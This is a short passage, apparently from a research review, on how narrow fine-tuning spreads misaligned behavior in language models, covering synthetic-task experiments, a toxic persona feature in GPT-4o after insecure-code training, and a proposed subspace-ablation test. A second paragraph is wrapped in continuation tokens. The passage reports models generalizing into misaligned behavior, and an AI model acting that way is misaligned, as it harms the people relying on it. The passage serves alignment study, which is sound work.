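Askin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial sequences with no human authors. Every task had two valid kinds of answer, and the researchers labeled one "misaligned." Training a model to give that kind of answer in one setting made it do so in others, so this form of spread doesn't require a humanlike persona. For a hard task, the spread was broader when pretraining had included more of the "misaligned" answers. This is direct evidence that earlier training can affect how far behavior learned later spreads, though only in an artificial setting.

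Insecure code remains the hardest case to explain if fine-tuning recruits a single existing structure. The toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on insecure code, but Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the misalignment directions of models trained on advice and those trained on code. These findings could both be true if the two kinds of training share one feature and differ in several others. One could test this in a single model by measuring how far insecure-code fine-tuning moves it along Nadaf's subspace, and whether removing the subspace during that training prevents misalignment.
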